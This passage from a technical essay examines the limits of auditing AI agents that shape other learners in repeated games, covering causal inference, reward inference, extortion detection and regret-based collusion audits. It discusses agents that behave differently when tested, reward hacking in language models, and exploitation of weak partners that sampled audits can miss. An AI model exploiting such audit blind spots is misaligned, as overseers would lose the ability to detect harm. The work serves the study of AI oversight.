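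A similar bound holds when the records are only nearly identical. Suppose that the probability of any set of records differs by at most $d$ between the two worlds. Moving from the cooperative world to the extractive one can then lower the chance of clearing by at most $d$, and the larger error is at least $(1 - r - d)/2$, where $r$ is now the abstention rate in the cooperative world. With 20% abstention and $d = 0.1$, the larger error is at least 35%.

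Behera and Payal also built a test from 272 pairs of simulated histories about access permissions, scheduling and shared computing capacity, each lasting 50 rounds. The visible records in each pair were byte-for-byte identical, but the update was safe in one history and harmful in the other. Each of nine audit rules, ranging from a fixed threshold to adaptive statistical tests, gave the same decisions for both histories in every pair. This result was certain in advance, because the program that generated the pairs rejected any whose records differed. It confirms that no hidden information leaked to the rules, but does not show how often such pairs arise in practice. Behera and Payal acknowledge this and describe the underlying argument as standard.

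Their second experiment, which is more informative, gave a monitoring program fresh data on whether people in each affected group came to harm after the update. After 1,000 observations per history, the monitor had held back 63% of the harmful updates and cleared none of the safe ones. By 5,000, it had decided every case correctly. But it did worse in a harder set of 18 test conditions, which had smaller differences between safe and harmful updates, rarer groups or missing data. It reached the required reliability within 20,000 observations in only four of them.

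In the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent of this fresh data would be rounds 71 to 100. These rounds would expose a shaper that had been waiting to defect, but they would not help establish the baseline, because they also come from the game with the shaper.

### The fundamental problem of causal inference

The difficulty with the baseline is an instance of what Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Let $u$ be a single unit of study, such as a person or a learner. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the outcome if $u$ receives a treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome if it receives a control $c$. The effect of the treatment on $u$ is

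$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u),$$

and nobody can observe both terms for the same unit. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program can't also spend that year on the standard one. In the 100-round game, $Y_t(u)$ is 40, and $Y_c(u)$ is 0 in one world and 100 in the other. Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some other cause, so the need for a baseline isn't peculiar to disputes about exploitation.

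Holland still thought causal inference was possible. People learn what a light switch does by flicking it on and off. This works because they assume that the light would respond the same way at another time, and that an earlier flick hasn't changed the room. He called these assumptions temporal stability and causal transience.

Comparing a learner's scores against two partners assumes that playing the first doesn't change how it plays the second. A learner violates this assumption almost by definition, since a shaper works by changing what the learner will do later. If an auditor lets the learner play the shaper first and a tit-for-tat partner afterward, the second score will partly reflect what the shaper taught it. If the auditor reverses the order, the score against the shaper will partly reflect what the learner learned from the tit-for-tat partner.

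Another approach is to find two units that would respond alike and give the treatment to one and the control to the other. Two copies of a bidding program in the same state might qualify, but two advertisers with different budgets and customers probably wouldn't.

Holland's statistical solution replaces the effect on an individual with an average effect. If an experimenter randomly assigns many learners to either the shaper or an ordinary partner, the difference between the two groups' average payoffs estimates the average effect of the shaping. But *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) describes a model with one two-valued cause and one two-valued effect in which such data don't settle individual cases. Different mixes of individual responses can fit all the observational and experimental data in the model and still imply different answers about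 what would have happened to a particular individual.

Suppose half the learners end up with a payoff of 1 and half with 0, whether or not the shaper is involved. The shaping may have changed nobody's payoff, or it may have raised half the learners from 0 to 1 and lowered the other half from 1 to 0. A randomized experiment would give the same results in both cases, with an average effect of zero, but the expected harm, as Richens and colleagues define it, is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

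### Where the argument lapses

The second premise depends on the choice of baseline. An auditor with the payoff table can calculate that the learner's guaranteed minimum in the 100-round game is 0 and that the learner finished 40 above it. The auditor can also use the best single action in hindsight as the baseline. Defecting in every round against the shaper's actual moves would have earned 140, which is 100 more than the learner earned. Neither calculation requires guessing what another partner would have done.

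An auditor who adopts one of these baselines avoids the argument about outcomes but faces the drawbacks described earlier. Under the guaranteed minimum, nearly nothing done to a no-regret learner counts as extractive, while under the hindsight baseline even steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner does.

#### Running the missing game

If the learner is a program, an auditor may be able to run it again to find out what it would have earned without the shaper. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that can rewind an interaction to an earlier point, change something and continue from there. It can also keep the random seed fixed, so that both branches get the same random draws. The auditor could restore the learner to its state before round 1, replace the shaper with tit-for-tat and record the learner's score.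 For measuring the shaper's effect, the two runs involve the same unit, so the auditor has observed both of Holland's terms.

Déletang and colleagues used their simulator to distinguish two agents that looked alike when only observed. Each had to walk down a corridor and turn left or right to reach a reward. Agent A had trained in mazes where the reward was always on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B had trained with every combination of floor and reward position. In mazes like A's, both went to the reward at least 98% of the time. When the experimenters moved the reward without regard to the floor, B still found it more than 99% of the time, while A did little better than chance because it had been following the floor.

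According to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), estimating a counterfactual by replaying data requires knowing every functional dependency on the causal paths between the change and the measurement. To rerun a learner in a repeated game, an auditor therefore needs to know the learner's update rule and the substitute partner's rule, because each reacts to the other. In an auction, the auditor would usually need to know the other bidders' rules as well.

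Someone also has to choose which partner to substitute. The two worlds in the table differ only on this point, and the simulator can't resolve it, though the auditor might learn from other sources who the earlier partner was. Rerunning the learner also does not show what the shaper's purpose was.

#### Ruling out worlds

An auditor who knows enough about the situation may be able to rule out one member of a matching pair. In the 100-round game, the auditor would only need to learn that every other available partner always defected. The shaping would then have left the learner 40 better off than it would have been with any of those partners.

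Knowledge of how the shaper works can have the same effect. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* assumes an opponent that responds to the learner's last $m$ policies by a fixed rule. Once the learner has kept one policy for $m$ games, the opponent's response also stays fixed. A similar assumption for single moves would be that the shaper's reply depends only on the learner's last ten moves, with no randomness. After 70 rounds of cooperation from the learner, the shaper would then have to reply in round 71 as it did in round 70. A record of 70 mutually cooperative rounds would therefore guarantee that the shaper will cooperate for as long as the learner does.

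The shaper in the full game breaks this assumption, since it switched to defection while the learner's moves stayed the same. It must have been responding to something other than the learner's recent moves, perhaps the round number. An auditor who relied on the short-memory assumption at round 70 would have confidently reached the wrong conclusion.

Without any such assumption, a record can fail to show that a large loss was avoidable. In their 2012 paper, Arora and colleagues construct an opponent that reacts only to the learner's opening move. If the learner opens with a certain action, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does; otherwise it loses nothing. A learner that opens with the wrong action has an ordinary regret of zero because, given the earlier rounds, no other choice in any single round would have reduced that round's loss. Yet a different opening would have avoided the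 whole loss. That learner's record would be the same against an opponent that imposes a loss of 1 from the second round on, however the learner opens.

This gap can narrow when both players use the slow-reacting no-regret algorithms described earlier, such as multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts toward the actions that have performed best. Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that the learner's policy regret then exceeds its ordinary regret bound by at most an amount that becomes negligible per round. But policy regret in this theorem involves replacing only the learner's last few moves before each round, so the result doesn't cover a wholly different history.

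#### More data, and better candidates

If extractive and cooperative shaping leave identical records, collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove this for a class of causal models. Among all the models that fit the observed data, they find the two that disagree most often about the results of interventions (deliberate changes to the system). In the worst case, any method that chooses a model from observations alone has an expected error rate of at least half the rate at which those two disagree. The bound stays above zero however many observations the method gets, as long as the two models differ only in situations that never arise without an intervention.

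Image classifiers trained on 60,000 pictures of three-digit numbers illustrate the problem. In these pictures, ink color was correlated with digit size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' answers differed from the answers based on shape 26% of the time.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also give a procedure for getting past the bound. It starts with a set of candidate models and picks an intervention on which their predictions differ. It then carries out that intervention on the real system, discards the candidates that predicted wrongly, and repeats until no permitted intervention separates those that remain. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate agrees with it on all permitted interventions. For the classifiers, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. An auditor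 could do the same with a shaper by choosing learner moves for which the remaining explanations of the shaper's behavior predict different responses.

The guarantee depends on the original list of candidates. When a classifier bypassed an internal step that every candidate relied on, the procedure could issue a false certificate with no sign that it was invalid. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of these false certificates. An auditor who assumes that every shaper either plays tit-for-tat or always defects runs the same risk. The procedure also requires the system to behave the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, argues that when an agent can recognize a test and adapt to it, no amount of sampling within that test can in general correct for this.

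### The scope of "cannot"

If an auditor has only records and cannot exclude either world in some matching pair, no rule applied to those records will be right in every world that remains possible. This holds regardless of the auditor's skill or computing power, because the proof of the error bound allows any rule.

Some records aren't ambiguous in this way. If the learner defects in every round while the shaper cooperates, the learner earns 200, the most the payoff table allows over 100 rounds. No other partner could have given it more, so the shaping was not extractive in the outcome sense, unless the learner would have earned more by staying out of the game. The shaper's purpose might still be in doubt, because it could have tried to exploit the learner and failed.

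An auditor facing an ambiguous record can also rely on base rates. Suppose experience suggests that one in a hundred shapers with a given record is extractive. Clearing all of them would be wrong 1% of the time, which may be good enough for many purposes. The error bound still applies, because the auditor is always wrong about the extractive shapers and never wrong about the cooperative ones. But the 1% figure comes from knowledge about shapers in general, which somebody had to get by means other than reading records like this one. Clearing every shaper also does little for the learners who met the extractive ones.

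## What the shaper is pursuing

To find out whether a shaper set out to take value from the learner, an auditor can study its moves or ask the developer for the reward code, the agent's instructions and the training records. Reading these materials goes beyond a behavioral audit, and it can help the auditor answer questions they can't answer from the moves alone.

### Inferring goals from moves

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what an agent is pursuing from its behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem starts from the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

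A shaper's behavior is usually consistent with many objectives. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting raises the shaper's payoff by 1 and lowers the learner's by 2, whatever the learner does. Defection is therefore the best move both for a shaper that wants a high payoff for itself and for one that only wants the learner to do badly.

Cooperation is just as ambiguous. Suppose the learner plays tit-for-tat. A selfish shaper that defects once gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, when it returns to cooperating and the learner retaliates, so it will cooperate if it values the next round at more than half of the current one. A shaper that maximizes the sum of both payoffs will cooperate even if it ignores the future, because cooperating raises the total by 1 in any round. A patient, selfish shaper can therefore make the same moves as a shortsighted, generous one.

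These explanations assume that the shaper is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior, including any biases and mistakes. A pair explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce $\pi$ regardless. A policy alone therefore rules out no reward function. More observation wouldn't help, since the theorem already gives the observer complete knowledge of the policy and the environment.

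Three explanations are available for any policy. Let $R$ pay 1 for whatever move the policy makes and 0 for any other move.

| Agent | Its reward | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R$ | takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | $-R$ | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | follows the policy whatever the reward |

The same method works on richer explanations. Three of them fit the shaper that cooperated for 70 rounds and then defected for 30, and only the first gives it an extractive purpose. The shaper may have wanted the learner to lose and pursued that goal skillfully, wanted the learner to do well but chosen the worst means every time, or followed a fixed schedule without wanting anything.

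Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the right pair of planner and reward, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that explains a policy can also generate it, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the table are among the simplest because they need little beyond the policy. An explanation that people would find sensible must also specify the agent's particular biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that this makes it longer. Simplicity also can't determine whether the agent wants something or its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs and gives another explanation of about the same length.

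These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They are also consistent with the fact that people constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

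Few auditors will worry about an anti-rational shaper, but a milder form of the problem could easily come up. The faulty tit-for-tat player described earlier, which misreads cooperation as defection, has a harmless goal and a bad planner, while a shaper that planned its 30 defections has a harmful goal and a good planner.

### What competence leaves open

Assuming that the shaper is competent removes the mirror images, but some ambiguity remains, which Skalse and Abate (2024) characterize exactly in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One standard model they analyze is a noisily rational agent, which takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. Two reward functions give such an agent the same policy if and only if they differ by a combination of two changes.

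One is known as potential shaping, which has nothing to do with opponent shaping. It pays the agent a bonus for entering a situation and takes the bonus back when the agent leaves. If $s$ is the situation before a move $a$, $s'$ the situation after it, $\gamma$ the weight the agent puts on the next step relative to the current one, and $\Phi$ any function that gives each situation a value, the new reward is

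$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The other change moves reward between the possible consequences of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

In the environment where the auditor watched the agent, neither change does any damage. Every reward function that fits the behavior ranks all possible policies in the same order. (This isn't true of a perfectly rational agent. It reveals only which actions are best, so two reward functions can agree on the best policy and disagree about the rest.)

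Shapers with different rewards can behave alike until the environment changes, and for a shaper, the learner is part of the environment. Suppose a learner cooperates half the time in the round after the shaper cooperates. One shaper gets a reward of 1 for cooperating. Another gets 2 for cooperating if the learner cooperates in the next round, and 0 if it doesn't. Both get 0.5 for defecting. With this learner, both shapers expect 1 from cooperating, so they behave alike. With a learner that responds to cooperation only one time in ten, the second shaper expects 0.2 from cooperating and will mostly defect, while the first keeps cooperating as before.

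Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in how the environment responds, however small, two reward functions that both fit the old behavior can be as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. The same is true if the auditor applies the inferred reward with a different discount factor $\gamma$, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. So even a perfect analysis of how a shaper treated one learner gives no guarantee about what the shaper would want with another.

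The auditor's model of the shaper's competence also has to be right. An auditor who uses the noisy model can misjudge how noisy the shaper is and still recover the correct ranking of policies. According to Skalse and Abate, any other error in the model can make the full ranking wrong. If the auditor only wants to know which policies the shaper considers best, it is enough that the shaper takes its best actions most often and every other action sometimes.

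Rewards are also harder to infer in games. A game can have several equilibria, as Chicken does, so the players' rewards may not determine how they play. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this problem and a common remedy, which is to assume enough randomness in the players' choices that only one equilibrium remains. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) uses a model of this kind and gives conditions under which the observed play determines the rewards. When the conditions fail, its method returns all the rewards that fit. Both papers assume equilibrium play, but a shaper typically acts on a learner that hasn't reached an equilibrium yet.

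### What behavior implies about beliefs

Purpose involves beliefs as well as goals, because a shaper that takes value from a learner on purpose must expect the learner to lose. Bellot and colleagues studied how much an agent's behavior reveals about its beliefs, under assumptions that favor the observer. The observer knows the agent's goal and sees how well each decision turned out. The agent chooses whatever its causal model of the world predicts will work best, and the model is right about the effects of those decisions in the setting where the observer watched the agent. The observer doesn't know the rest of the model.

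Bellot and colleagues use the running example of an AI that chooses between two treatments. Its new patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the earlier patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything the observer has seen. Under one model, the first treatment will help 80% of the new patients and the second 20%. Under the other, the first will help 40% and the second 80%. The AI could hold either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

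Their theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, each decision either succeeds or fails, the agent has no other information about the individual case, and the new setting fixes some condition at a value $z$ that used to vary. The observer can rule out a decision $d'$ if and only if there is another decision $d$ for which

$$P_d(z, \text{success}) + P_{d'}(z, \text{failure}) > 1.$$

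Here $P_d(z, \text{success})$ is how often, in the old setting, the condition had the value $z$ and $d$ succeeded, and the other term is defined similarly. The sum for the two treatments is 0.6 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, so the observer can rule out neither.

Suppose the agent is a shaper that can either reciprocate or exploit, and that 40% of its past learners were patient. In the new setting, someone has made all the learners patient. Both terms are at most 0.4, so no record of its past games, however long, could rule out either choice. If 90% of the past learners had been patient, the record might be enough to rule one out. For example, if reciprocating had succeeded with a patient learner in 80% of games and exploiting had failed with a patient learner in 70%, the sum would be 1.5, so the observer could be sure that the shaper wouldn't exploit. The condition is this demanding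 because patience may have been correlated with something unobserved, such as a larger budget, and the agent may believe that the budget was what mattered.

If the agent knows that its setting has changed but nobody can say how, the observer can't rule anything out. But observing the agent in several settings never makes the predictions worse and can make them much more precise.

Bellot and colleagues also show that an agent's behavior limits the harm it could foresee to a range but doesn't generally determine the exact amount. As in the earlier example of the randomized experiment, suppose half of all learners do well with the shaper and half do well without it. A shaper that knows both figures might believe that it harms nobody or that it harms half of all learners, and its choices and their results would be the same either way.

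### Narrowing the set

An auditor who can change the game and assume the shaper is competent can learn a lot about what the shaper values. Suppose the shaper values its own payoff plus $w$ times the learner's. In a one-off round that the learner won't remember, defecting gains the shaper some amount $g$ and costs the learner some amount $l$, so the shaper will cooperate if $wl > g$. With the usual payoffs, $g$ is 1 and $l$ is 2, so if the shaper cooperates, $w$ is more than 0.5. If the auditor raises the gain to 1.8 and the shaper then defects, $w$ is less than 0.9. The auditor can use further rounds to narrow this range as much as they like. A shaper with a negative $w$ would reveal it by giving up some of its own payoff to reduce the learner's.

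Armstrong and Mindermann accept that if an agent is known to be rational, watching it in enough different environments can in principle determine its reward except for the scale and zero point, which do not affect what it prefers. They object that nobody has established that the agent is rational. An anti-rational agent with the opposite reward would behave the same way in every one of those environments.

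How serious this is depends on the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, who make systematic mistakes that psychologists have found hard to catalogue. The competence assumption is more plausible for a program that has trained until it earns nearly the maximum reward, and an auditor can test the program's skill on tasks where the goal isn't in dispute. But a shaper that plans well in general might still misjudge how one learner will react.

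In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used the competence assumption to recover a language model's reward. They trained a model to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to infer that reward from pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the original. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of text features and that the trained model's output usually has the higher reward. It starts with a wide range of possible weights and narrows the range with each batch of pairs. When they trained the original model on the inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real one.

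This is good evidence that reward inference can be useful, at least when an agent makes one decision at a time and no partner is learning from it. But the narrowing shows only that the data favor certain weights, given the features the method considers. If the real objective depends on something those features leave out, the spread can narrow around a wrong answer. Bou and colleagues treat any widening of the spread as a warning of this, but the spread doesn't necessarily widen when the model is wrong.

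### Reading the specification

A developer may be able to show the auditor what the shaper's reward was. If the code adds $w$ times the learner's payoff to the shaper's own, the auditor can read $w$ from the code without watching any games. A value of −1 would mean the developer rewarded the shaper for the learner's losses.

An experiment with ShapeLLM, the training method that Garcia Segura and colleagues developed for language models, shows why it helps to know the shaper's rewards. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. For this experiment, they raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. Two naive learners had defected against each other, but every run with this shaper ended in mutual cooperation.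 An auditor with the moves and the standard payoff table would see the shaper repeatedly accept 3 when it could have defected for 4, and might attribute this to patience or generosity. With the altered table, the auditor would see that the shaper was taking the largest reward available.

The code also shows how far ahead the agent was trained to look. A ShapeLLM shaper trains on its total payoff over five successive games of 20 rounds, and the learner updates its policy after each game. When the total spans the learner's updates, as it does here, an auditor knows that training could reward the shaper for influencing them. Knowing the horizon also settles the question of the agent's patience, which Skalse and Abate showed can greatly affect the inferred reward.

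Training logs can make an innocent explanation hard to believe. In the standard version of the game, the shaper trained on its own payoff alone. It cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply. It stayed for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, then slowly cut back further. By the end it was earning 3.96 a round and the learner 0.10. When Garcia Segura and colleagues tried learners with different starting habits, the shapers stopped cooperating sooner with the more cooperative ones. A faulty input could produce 30 unprovoked defections in one game, but it would be unlikely to make the shaper's timing depend on how cooperative the learner was.

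### Where the specification falls short

The standard objective in shaping research is the shaper's own total payoff, with $w$ equal to 0. Under this objective, how the shaper treats another player depends on that player's strategy and on the game. It favors steady defection against an unconditional cooperator but cooperation with a tit-for-tat player in a long game. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained shapers with this objective, and the shapers exploited learners in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated with them in a game where joint action gives both sides their highest payoff.

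To infer the shaper's purpose from this objective, the auditor has to work out how the shaper could expect to gain from a particular learner. If the only plan that would benefit the shaper depends on the learner losing, a competent shaper's purpose is extractive, even though the learner's payoff does not appear in the code.

A trained model may also pursue something other than the reward in its code. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, and several goals can lead to the same score. In the corridor experiment described earlier, for example, one of the two agents had learned to follow the type of floor instead of the reward.

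The gap can be harder to spot in language models. Bou and colleagues point out that the goals a model picks up in training aren't written down anywhere, and they cite experiments in which training on a narrow task caused misbehavior well outside that task. *IR³* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing the objective a language model learned and searching it for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend. Such a method is useful mainly because developers can't assume that a model learned the objective they specified.

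A shaper could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer trains one to maximize the two players' total payoff, using only the prisoner's dilemma. In that game the total rises whenever the learner becomes more cooperative, so the shaper might learn to pursue the learner's compliance for its own sake. It would then keep pushing for compliance in another game where compliance lowers the learner's payoff by more than it raises the shaper's.

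Bellot and colleagues calculated how much such a mismatch weakens prediction. Suppose the medical AI's own idea of recovery agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that the official measure counts as successes. Without the mismatch, the observer could be sure that the AI's preference for the first treatment over the second was at least −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The mismatch lowers that bound to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of recovery are related, the bound drops to −1, the lowest possible value.

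Even a benevolent reward that the shaper has learned correctly can lead to a poor result. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered a version of ShapeLLM in which the shaper's reward was the sum of both sides' payoffs. They report that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. Cooperating raises the shaper's reward by 2 whatever the learner does, because the two payoffs add up to 6 when both cooperate, 4 when only one does and 2 when neither does. But the learner still gains 1 by defecting. The learner therefore gets 4 and the shaper's own payoff is 0, for a total of 4 when 6 was possible.

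A shaper that retaliated might have taught the learner to cooperate. But each retaliation would have left it 2 worse off in the short run, and a learner has no reason to start cooperating if the other side always cooperates. Compared with mutual defection, the learner is 3 better off and the shaper's owner is 1 worse off. The learner's gain makes this cooperative shaping in the outcome sense, but an auditor who saw only the moves might well conclude that the learner was exploiting the shaper.

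Rewarding a shaper for the total payoff doesn't always protect the learner, either. In the three-action game of Deng and colleagues, the selfish shaper's plan brought it 180 and the learner nothing. Settling on (Top, Left) would have produced a total of only 20, and (Bottom, Mid) a total of −200, so a shaper rewarded for the total would prefer the selfish plan to both. It would have to value the learner's payoff at 2.9 times its own to rate (Bottom, Mid) as highly as that plan.

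## What records alone can establish

A record can settle questions that concern only a shaper's moves. Suppose a trading platform forbids agents from defecting right after a round in which both sides cooperated. In the 100-round game, the shaper broke this rule once, in round 71. It broke the rule whether it planned the switch or misread its input, and regardless of what the learner would have earned with another partner. The earlier bound on an auditor's errors does not apply here, because it requires two worlds with the same record but different correct verdicts.

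But the platform's rule is crude. It would flag a shaper that defected once by accident and miss one that defected from the first round on. Researchers have found properties of the record that come closer to what people mean by exploitation. The best developed of these concern extortion and regret.

### Recognizing extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can sometimes fix the ratio between the two sides' long-run gains, whatever the other player does. The player needs to remember only the previous round. Let $p_1$ be its probability of cooperating after both cooperated, $p_2$ after it cooperated and the other defected, $p_3$ after it defected and the other cooperated, and $p_4$ after both defected. With the payoffs used here, the player fixes the ratio if

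$$p_4 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p_1 = p_2 + p_3.$$

Its average score is then $\chi$ times the other's, where

$$\chi = \frac{2(1-p_2) - p_3}{2p_3 - (1-p_2)}.$$

Tit-for-tat has the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0, which gives $\chi = 1$, so both sides score the same. An extortioner has a $\chi$ above 1.

The probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, for example, give $\chi = 2$. If the learner always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 80% of rounds, and the learner averages 0.6 while the extortioner averages 1.2. The learner can lower the extortioner's average by defecting, but its own average then falls by half as much.

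Even so, 0.6 is better than the 0 that both would get from mutual defection. Measured from that baseline, extortion is cooperative shaping in the outcome sense. An auditor who finds extortion therefore learns how the two sides are splitting their gains, but has not shown that the learner has lost anything.

Real records rarely fit the equations exactly, so Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) measure how close a player comes to fitting them in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They count how often the player cooperated after each of the four outcomes, find the nearest set of probabilities that would fix the ratio, and report the squared distance along with the corresponding $\chi$. A small distance and a $\chi$ above 1 are grounds for suspecting extortion. The method needs no access to the player's code and also works on players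 with much longer memories.

The method needs a fair amount of play. In a 20-round example, a known extortioner had true probabilities of 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 (the payoffs differed from those used here). The estimates were 2/2, 1/5, 3/8 and 0/4, the first based on only two rounds. For their main results, Knight and colleagues used matches of 2,000 rounds and repeated each one 60 times. With that much data, the median estimates of the ratio $\chi$ for three known extortioners were 2.005, 3.028 and 4.003, close to the designed values of 2, 3 and 4.

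More play doesn't help if some outcomes never occur. If a player's partner always cooperates, we can't observe how the player responds to defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall rate of cooperation. They therefore treat a player that has always cooperated with a cooperator as one that would cooperate after any outcome, which places it far from extortion. This is a reasonable guess about most players, but it places a shaper that is waiting to defect just as far from extortion.

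The shaper in the 100-round game would probably escape suspicion even after defecting 30 times. It cooperated after 69 of the 70 rounds of mutual cooperation and after none of the rounds in which it exploited the learner. With the gaps filled in, its squared distance from the nearest match is about 0.5, whereas the known extortioners averaged about 0.02. An extortioner has to go back to cooperating some of the time to give the learner a reason to cooperate, but a shaper that plans to exploit the learner once and leave does not.

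Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament among 204 strategies from an open-source library, in which mutual cooperation scored 3 points a round and mutual defection 1. The extortioner with a $\chi$ of 2 outscored its opponent in 85% of its matches but came 200th overall, with an average of 1.82, because it spent about two thirds of its rounds in mutual defection. The top strategy averaged 2.94 and outscored its opponent in only 23% of matches.

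The best performers had been trained to maximize their total score. They cooperated with one another and behaved like extortioners toward many of the weaker strategies. Nobody had specified this behavior, and a player that remembers only one round can't produce it.

Whether a strategy extorts therefore depends on its opponent. An auditor who examined only a top strategy's games against other strong strategies would find nothing wrong, and would have to look at its games against weak ones to see the extortion. The ShapeLLM shapers described earlier also treated the more cooperative learners worse. An audit that samples a shaper's partners without regard to their strength could easily miss the ones it exploits.

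### Auditing prices by regret

The most complete proposal for a behavioral audit comes from work on price-fixing. Under the prevailing reading of American antitrust law, sellers are liable for collusion only if they made an express agreement. But pricing algorithms can reach high prices without communicating. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators require sellers' algorithms to pass a statistical test on the data they produce.

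The test treats a seller as non-collusive if its pricing is close to the optimal response to its market. A seller that prices above the most profitable level, given its rivals' prices, is giving up profit, which makes little sense unless it expects them to keep their prices high too. The test measures this lost profit by swap regret, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor checks whether another price would have earned more in the same rounds.

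A seller can pass the audit regardless of what its rivals do, and it can respond to information the regulator doesn't have. For instance, hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher. Their prices move together, but each hotel is responding optimally, so none has any regret.

For every round, the seller must hand over the price it posted, the demand at that price, and the probabilities with which its algorithm chose among the possible prices. The probabilities let the auditor estimate what other prices would have brought in. Suppose the algorithm posts a price of 0.50 in 1% of rounds, chosen at random, and 40% of buyers accept it. The auditor divides the demand in those rounds, 0.4, by 0.01, which gives 40, and enters 0 for all other rounds. The average over all rounds is 0.4, which matches the share of buyers who accept that price.

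The regulator sets a range of plausible costs and a target $r$ for the regret per round. Let $\hat{R}(c)$ be the seller's estimated regret if its cost is $c$, and $\delta$ a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if

$$\min_{c} \hat{R}(c) + \delta \;\le\; 2r,$$

where the minimum covers every cost in the range. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost will almost certainly fail.

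"Enough" can be a great deal. If there are $k$ possible prices, the highest is $\bar{p}$, the algorithm posts each with probability at least $\underline{\pi}$ in every round, and the acceptable chance of error is $\alpha$, the guarantee holds once the number of rounds $T$ satisfies

$$T \;\ge\; 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2.$$

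For ten prices up to 1, each posted at least 0.5% of the time, with a target of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 27 billion rounds. That is the worst case, so less data may often be enough. Still, the audit looks better suited to online advertising than to hotels.

Having to post every price now and then also burdens sellers, some of whom have good reasons to avoid certain prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped this requirement. If the seller had no chance of posting a price in some round, the auditor assumes demand at that price would have been as high as the data allow. Since demand doesn't rise with price, that limit is the demand at the nearest lower price the seller might have posted.

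Suppose a seller always posts 0.50 and sells to 40% of buyers. The auditor assumes the seller could also have sold to 40% at 0.60, earning 0.04 more a round. The seller can clear itself by occasionally trying 0.60 and showing that sales drop.

If two different markets could have produced the same data, the auditor sensibly assumes the one that makes the seller look worse and leaves it to the seller to supply better evidence. Some competitive sellers will fail as a result. Hartline and colleagues proved that any audit that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret must be at least this strict.

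The audit tests only what a seller did. A seller could secretly toss a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one, and it would pass if the competitive one ran. Hartline and colleagues accept this result and prove that no test of the data could avoid it, because the data contain no trace of the algorithm that didn't run.

### Why ordinary regret isn't enough

Ordinary regret compares the seller only with the best single price and is easier to keep low, but the 2024 proposal gives an example of what would go wrong if a regulator used it. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and competition would lead them to charge about 0.50 and 0.55. The second seller instead charges everyone 0.66. The first can recognize buyers who place a low value on both goods, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

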